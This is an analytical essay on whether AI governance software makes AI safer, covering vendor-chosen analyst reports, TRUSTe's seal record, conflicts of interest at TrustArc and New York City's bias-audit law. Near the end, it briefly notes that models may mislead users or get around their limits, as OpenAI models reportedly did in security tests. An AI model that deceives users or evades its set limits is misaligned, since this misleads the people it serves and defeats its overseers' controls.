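Most readers get analyst reports only from vendors that did well in them. IBM's web page *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* offers the full report to anyone who fills in a registration form. Microsoft distributes an excerpt of IDC's report that profiles only Microsoft. The profile mentions a weakness, the risk of becoming dependent on Microsoft's products, but readers can't compare it with the weaknesses IDC found in the other 19 vendors.

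Vendors also choose their words carefully. LatticeFlow AI (2026) announced its "recognition" in Gartner's Magic Quadrant without stating its position, and it isn't one of the 13 vendors on the chart. Trustible also used "Recognized" in its first headline, on 17 June, but changed it to "Mentioned" when it reissued the announcement on 22 July. The three titles in Monitaur's *Visionary. Customer Favorite. Leader* come from three different research firms, and Gartner's is the least flattering. Monitaur also misquotes Gartner's market forecast for 2030 as "$1,434 billion", which is a thousand times too high.

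Another reason for caution is that vendors commonly pay analyst firms for research, advice and the right to hand out favourable reports. Gartner describes itself as a partner to both executives and "technology providers", so its customers include companies of the kind it rates. G2 says that thousands of software companies work with it to build their reputations. This doesn't show that a vendor can buy a better position, and what TrustArc pays any of these firms is unknown. But a vendor with a large budget can afford more meetings with analysts and can make sure that buyers see the resulting reports.

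The analysts' methods have limits too. Schubmehl and Kuppuswamy say that IDC's analysts base their scores on surveys and interviews with vendors, public information and users' experiences. They don't mention running the products, for example on a biased hiring model to see whether each one detects the bias. Half of a vendor's position on IDC's chart also depends on how well its strategy fits a forecast of what customers will need in three to five years. In a disclaimer that OneTrust reproduces, Gartner describes its publications as opinions rather than statements of fact and advises against choosing only the vendors with the highest ratings.

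## Does this kind of software make AI safer?

AI governance software can make an organisation's use of AI safer if it leads somebody to change or stop a harmful system. There is good reason to think this sometimes happens, but little direct evidence of how often. The closest evidence comes from privacy seals and bias audits of hiring software, and much of it is discouraging.

The case for the software starts with the inventory, because an organisation can't test, fix or switch off a system it doesn't know it has. Gartner calls a central inventory "foundational". A required review then gives someone the chance to reject a system. If a reviewer learns that the supplier of a hiring tool has never tested it for bias, the company can wait for the supplier to test it before using it on applicants.

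Both benefits depend on what people do. New York City's yearly report on the algorithmic tools its agencies use covered a record number in March 2026. But the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, according to a state audit covered by City & State (2026). The record could therefore reflect more AI or just better reporting, and it doesn't show how many tools are missing. A review also does little if the reviewer has no power to refuse or never uses it.

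### Gartner's survey

The most direct evidence for the software is a Gartner survey of 360 organisations from the second quarter of 2025. Those with an AI governance platform were 3.4 times as likely as those without one to govern their AI with "high effectiveness". In its announcement, Gartner doesn't define high effectiveness, explain who judged it or give the underlying percentages. To use two invented examples, the ratio could come from 34% against 10% or from 6.8% against 2%. In the second case, more than nine in ten organisations with a platform would not have governed their AI with high effectiveness.

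Even a large gap wouldn't show that the software caused the result. A big bank with strict regulators, a legal department and a large budget is more likely than a small retailer to buy a platform, and more likely to govern its AI well without one. Good governance could also lead to the purchase, since a company may buy a platform because it already has the staff and rules to use it. And if the organisations rated themselves, those that had just paid for a platform may have rated themselves too highly. A better study would give the software to some randomly chosen departments a year before the others and count the problems with AI in each group.

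A study of whether this software makes AI safer would have to count harms, too. A company can have a complete inventory, punctual reviews and tidy records while its credit model turns down people who would have repaid their loans. Gartner also projects that effective governance technology could cut regulatory expenses by 20%, which is a reason to buy it but is not evidence of safety.

### The checkbox objection

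Critics use the term "checkbox governance" for compliance work that produces documents without changing how a system behaves. The law professor Ari Waldman made this objection to privacy compliance in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), after watching product demonstrations and interviewing engineers, privacy staff and software vendors' executives.

Waldman borrows a theory from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how employers responded to US laws against discrimination. Legislators write a vague duty, such as designing products with privacy in mind. Compliance staff and vendors then decide what the duty means in practice. They tend to treat it as a matter of protecting the company from fines and lawsuits, and they produce policies, checklists and templates for that purpose. Eventually judges and regulators accept those documents as proof that the company has obeyed the law, whether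 or not anyone's privacy has improved.

Some of the interviews fit this account well. A former Google employee remembered a manager explaining that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Eleven of 13 compliance professionals agreed with a colleague who said that companies document everything to have a log "when someone comes after us". Regulators had also required an outside assessment of Google's privacy programme, and Waldman found that the assessor based key conclusions on Google's own statements. TRUSTe's rules allow the same weakness, because TRUSTe relies on the client's answers and on evidence the client selects.

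Waldman names Nymity, which sold automated templates for privacy programmes, among the vendors. TrustArc's *Privacy Notice* (2026) lists Nymity, now called TrustArc Canada, as a subsidiary. In ProMarket's *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection*, Waldman adds that almost 72% of privacy vendors at some point presented their products as achieving general compliance with the EU's data protection law, though most products covered at most two or three of its requirements.

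This research explains how paperwork can replace protection, but a few dozen conversations can't show how often it does. Waldman also accepts that the same structures can work when a company takes them seriously. A possible fine of 4% of global revenue gets executives' attention, and a vendor can do things that a start-up can't do for itself. The interviewer in TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview* agrees with much of the critique but goes further than Waldman in defending privacy programmes, considering many of them "generally a good thing".

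A stronger reply is that documents give regulators and courts something to enforce. If a retailer has recorded that nobody tested its hiring tool, it can't later claim it thought somebody had. Waldman answers that a thick file can also protect the company, because a regulator or an injured customer who sees a completed risk assessment may give up. Both can be true, and much depends on whether an outsider with some power reads the file and compares it with what the system does.

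### TRUSTe's record with privacy seals

In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced that TRUSTe had agreed to settle charges of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had said on its website that it recertified companies with its privacy seals every year. The FTC alleged that it had failed to do this more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had failed to make clients stop calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe had to pay $200,000. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process.

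Chris Babel, then TRUSTe's chief executive, regretted that the company had not lived up to "our own standards" but described the problems as isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). TRUSTe put the missed reviews at less than 10% of the total, according to *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn. A missed review means only that TRUSTe hadn't checked the client, not that the client had done anything wrong. But a visitor who saw the seal couldn't tell whether TRUSTe had done the check.

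The case supports the argument that documents help enforcement, since the FTC could compare TRUSTe's written promises with what it did. It also shows that enforcement can be slow, as the settlement came about eight years after the first alleged failure.

Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, asked in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) whether certified websites deserved more trust than others. For about half a million of the most popular websites, Edelman compared TRUSTe's membership list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each web form to see how much junk mail followed. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned them for spyware.

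By this measure, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of the sites without the seal. Edelman points out that a seal is a reason to trust a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with about 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads.

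Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Dubious sites have the most to gain from a seal, so they will apply in large numbers if it is easy to get. The rival BBBOnLine privacy seal had stricter entry requirements, and only three of its 287 sites (about 1%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, though the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

TRUSTe (2006) replied to an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. This objection is partly fair, because TRUSTe set rules for privacy policies through its web seal, while SiteAdvisor checked for junk mail and spyware. Edelman, who disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledged the mismatch but argued that visitors take a seal as a sign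 of general good conduct. The study also doesn't show that certification made any site worse.

TRUSTe said that two of the four untrustworthy sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme, and that a third had never been certified and was on the list because of a database error. Carolyn Hodge, commenting for TRUSTe below the reply, credited Edelman with the removal of some companies, so an outsider's test had caught companies that TRUSTe's own process had missed or tolerated.

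Since then, TrustArc has changed owners, and its rules now end a certificate if the client doesn't complete its annual review in time. But the client's questionnaire is still central to the decision, and the AI certificate has too few known holders for anybody to repeat Edelman's comparison. It isn't known how many AI applicants TrustArc has turned down or how many certificates it has withdrawn, and the old record is a reason to ask the company for both numbers.

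### Selling the software, the advice and the certificate

TrustArc sells the compliance software, advises applicants on how to fix their shortfalls and then decides whether they pass. An applicant that fails might stop paying for all three. Edelman noted in 2009 that a certifier earned a fee for certifying a site and nothing for refusing, which is a simpler form of this conflict of interest. If a client adopts a policy template from TrustArc, TrustArc also judges its own work.

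ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars accredited certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, from offering consultancy on management systems. Their auditors may tell a company what is wrong but not how to fix it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, such as competence in AI. The TRUSTe seal uses TrustArc's own criteria, so these rules don't apply to it.

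Even with this separation, the client still pays the accredited certifier and can look for a more lenient one next time. Like TrustArc's certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI, and a well-managed company can still run a bad model. But a buyer has good reason to give more weight to the certificate whose issuer didn't help the applicant prepare.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University also chose third-party assessment, to reduce conflicts of interest, in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They define a third party as somebody outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the AI system. TrustArc normally meets that definition, since it doesn't build its clients' AI, but it is much less independent of the governance programme that it has advised on and then certifies.

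### What happened when New York required bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023, requires an independent auditor and published numbers, both of which a self-assessment lacks. The law is therefore a fairly favorable test of whether documentation can make hiring software safer.

Some employers stopped using AI hiring tools because of the law, even though the city wasn't enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This may not have helped applicants, because a recruiter reading applications without software can also be biased.

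*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how 267 employers responded to the law and found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices to applicants, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, since employers have wide discretion over whether their software falls under it. But the researchers suspected that employers with bad results were keeping them quiet, because a published audit showing bias could attract lawsuits. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client that ignoring the law was less risky than publishing such an audit.

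*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit the researchers could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Holistic AI, one of the vendors compared above, was among the most common auditors, with about a fifth of the reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, the usual warning sign. The audits did make possible problems public, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and does not stop an employer that publishes a bad ratio from continuing to use the tool.

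Many of the better ratios are also less reassuring than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.8, and there are another 50 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If it selected all 50, the rate would be 90 out of 150 and the ratio 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. With the missing applicants spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

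The data also had weaknesses. The law lets auditors pool results from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. It also allows artificial test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used some. In at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, so they contained no information about the tool. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

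Better software would solve only part of this problem. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes building a program that automates compliance with the law. The difficulties it lists include the data the law requires, the reliability of that data and the groups the law covers. A program that calculates impact ratios can't supply the sex of an applicant who didn't state it.

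The city's enforcement was also weak. The State Comptroller audited it in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also placed test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department.

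The 17 problems are the best evidence here for keeping documents, because the Comptroller's staff could find them only because the companies had published their audits. But the audits did little good until someone competent read them, even though they had been public the whole time. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

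### Do the governance tools themselves work?

A governance tool can also do harm if it measures the wrong thing. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report from the research group World Privacy Forum, reviewed 18 AI governance tools used by governments and international bodies around the world. Of these, 38% included "faulty fixes", according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*. These were ineffective or unsuitable ways of measuring or correcting AI systems, such as a fairness measure designed for one purpose and applied to another. The review doesn't directly address TrustArc's templates or any other company's platform, but the danger is general. A manager who trusts a faulty fairness score may be less careful than one who has no score, and the World Privacy Forum warned in later comments to NIST that weak tools can create "a false sense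 of confidence".

Kim and colleagues tried to design a better assessment method. Assessors interview everyone involved with a system, from managers to the people it affects, and examine its data, models and test results. They then rate both the process and the outcomes against a written list of good practices and recommend improvements. The team tried the method on a program that labels business documents in a large private company and on one that allocates housing assistance in a public agency. They found specific problems in both, and six experts they interviewed were broadly positive about the method.

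Finding problems is an achievement, and a questionnaire filled in by one compliance officer would probably miss some of them. But Kim and colleagues don't try to show that a better process leads to better outcomes, which they say would require long-term studies across many fields. They also say that most existing methods for evaluating AI haven't been shown to be usable and effective. Governance software is therefore one of many tools whose effect on harm nobody has measured well.

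### Which harms the software can reach

Governance software is most likely to help with harms that come from how an organisation uses AI, because staff can find out what a system is for, what data it receives and which laws apply to it. If a chatbot would send customers' records to a supplier with no contract to protect them, or a hiring tool has had no bias audit, a reviewer can see the problem on the form and stop the project. Software that blocks sensitive data while the system runs adds protection against leaks when staff ignore the rules.

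A model may itself behave unsafely. It may mislead its users, or get around the limits set for it, as OpenAI's models did in the security tests mentioned above. But the employee who fills in the questionnaire usually has no way of knowing about this. Finding such behaviour requires running the model in situations designed to provoke it and studying what it does, and often only the developer has the access to do this thoroughly.

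The inventory is still useful once somebody has found the fault. If a developer announces that one of its models is unsafe, a company with an accurate inventory can look up every product that uses the model and switch them off the same day.
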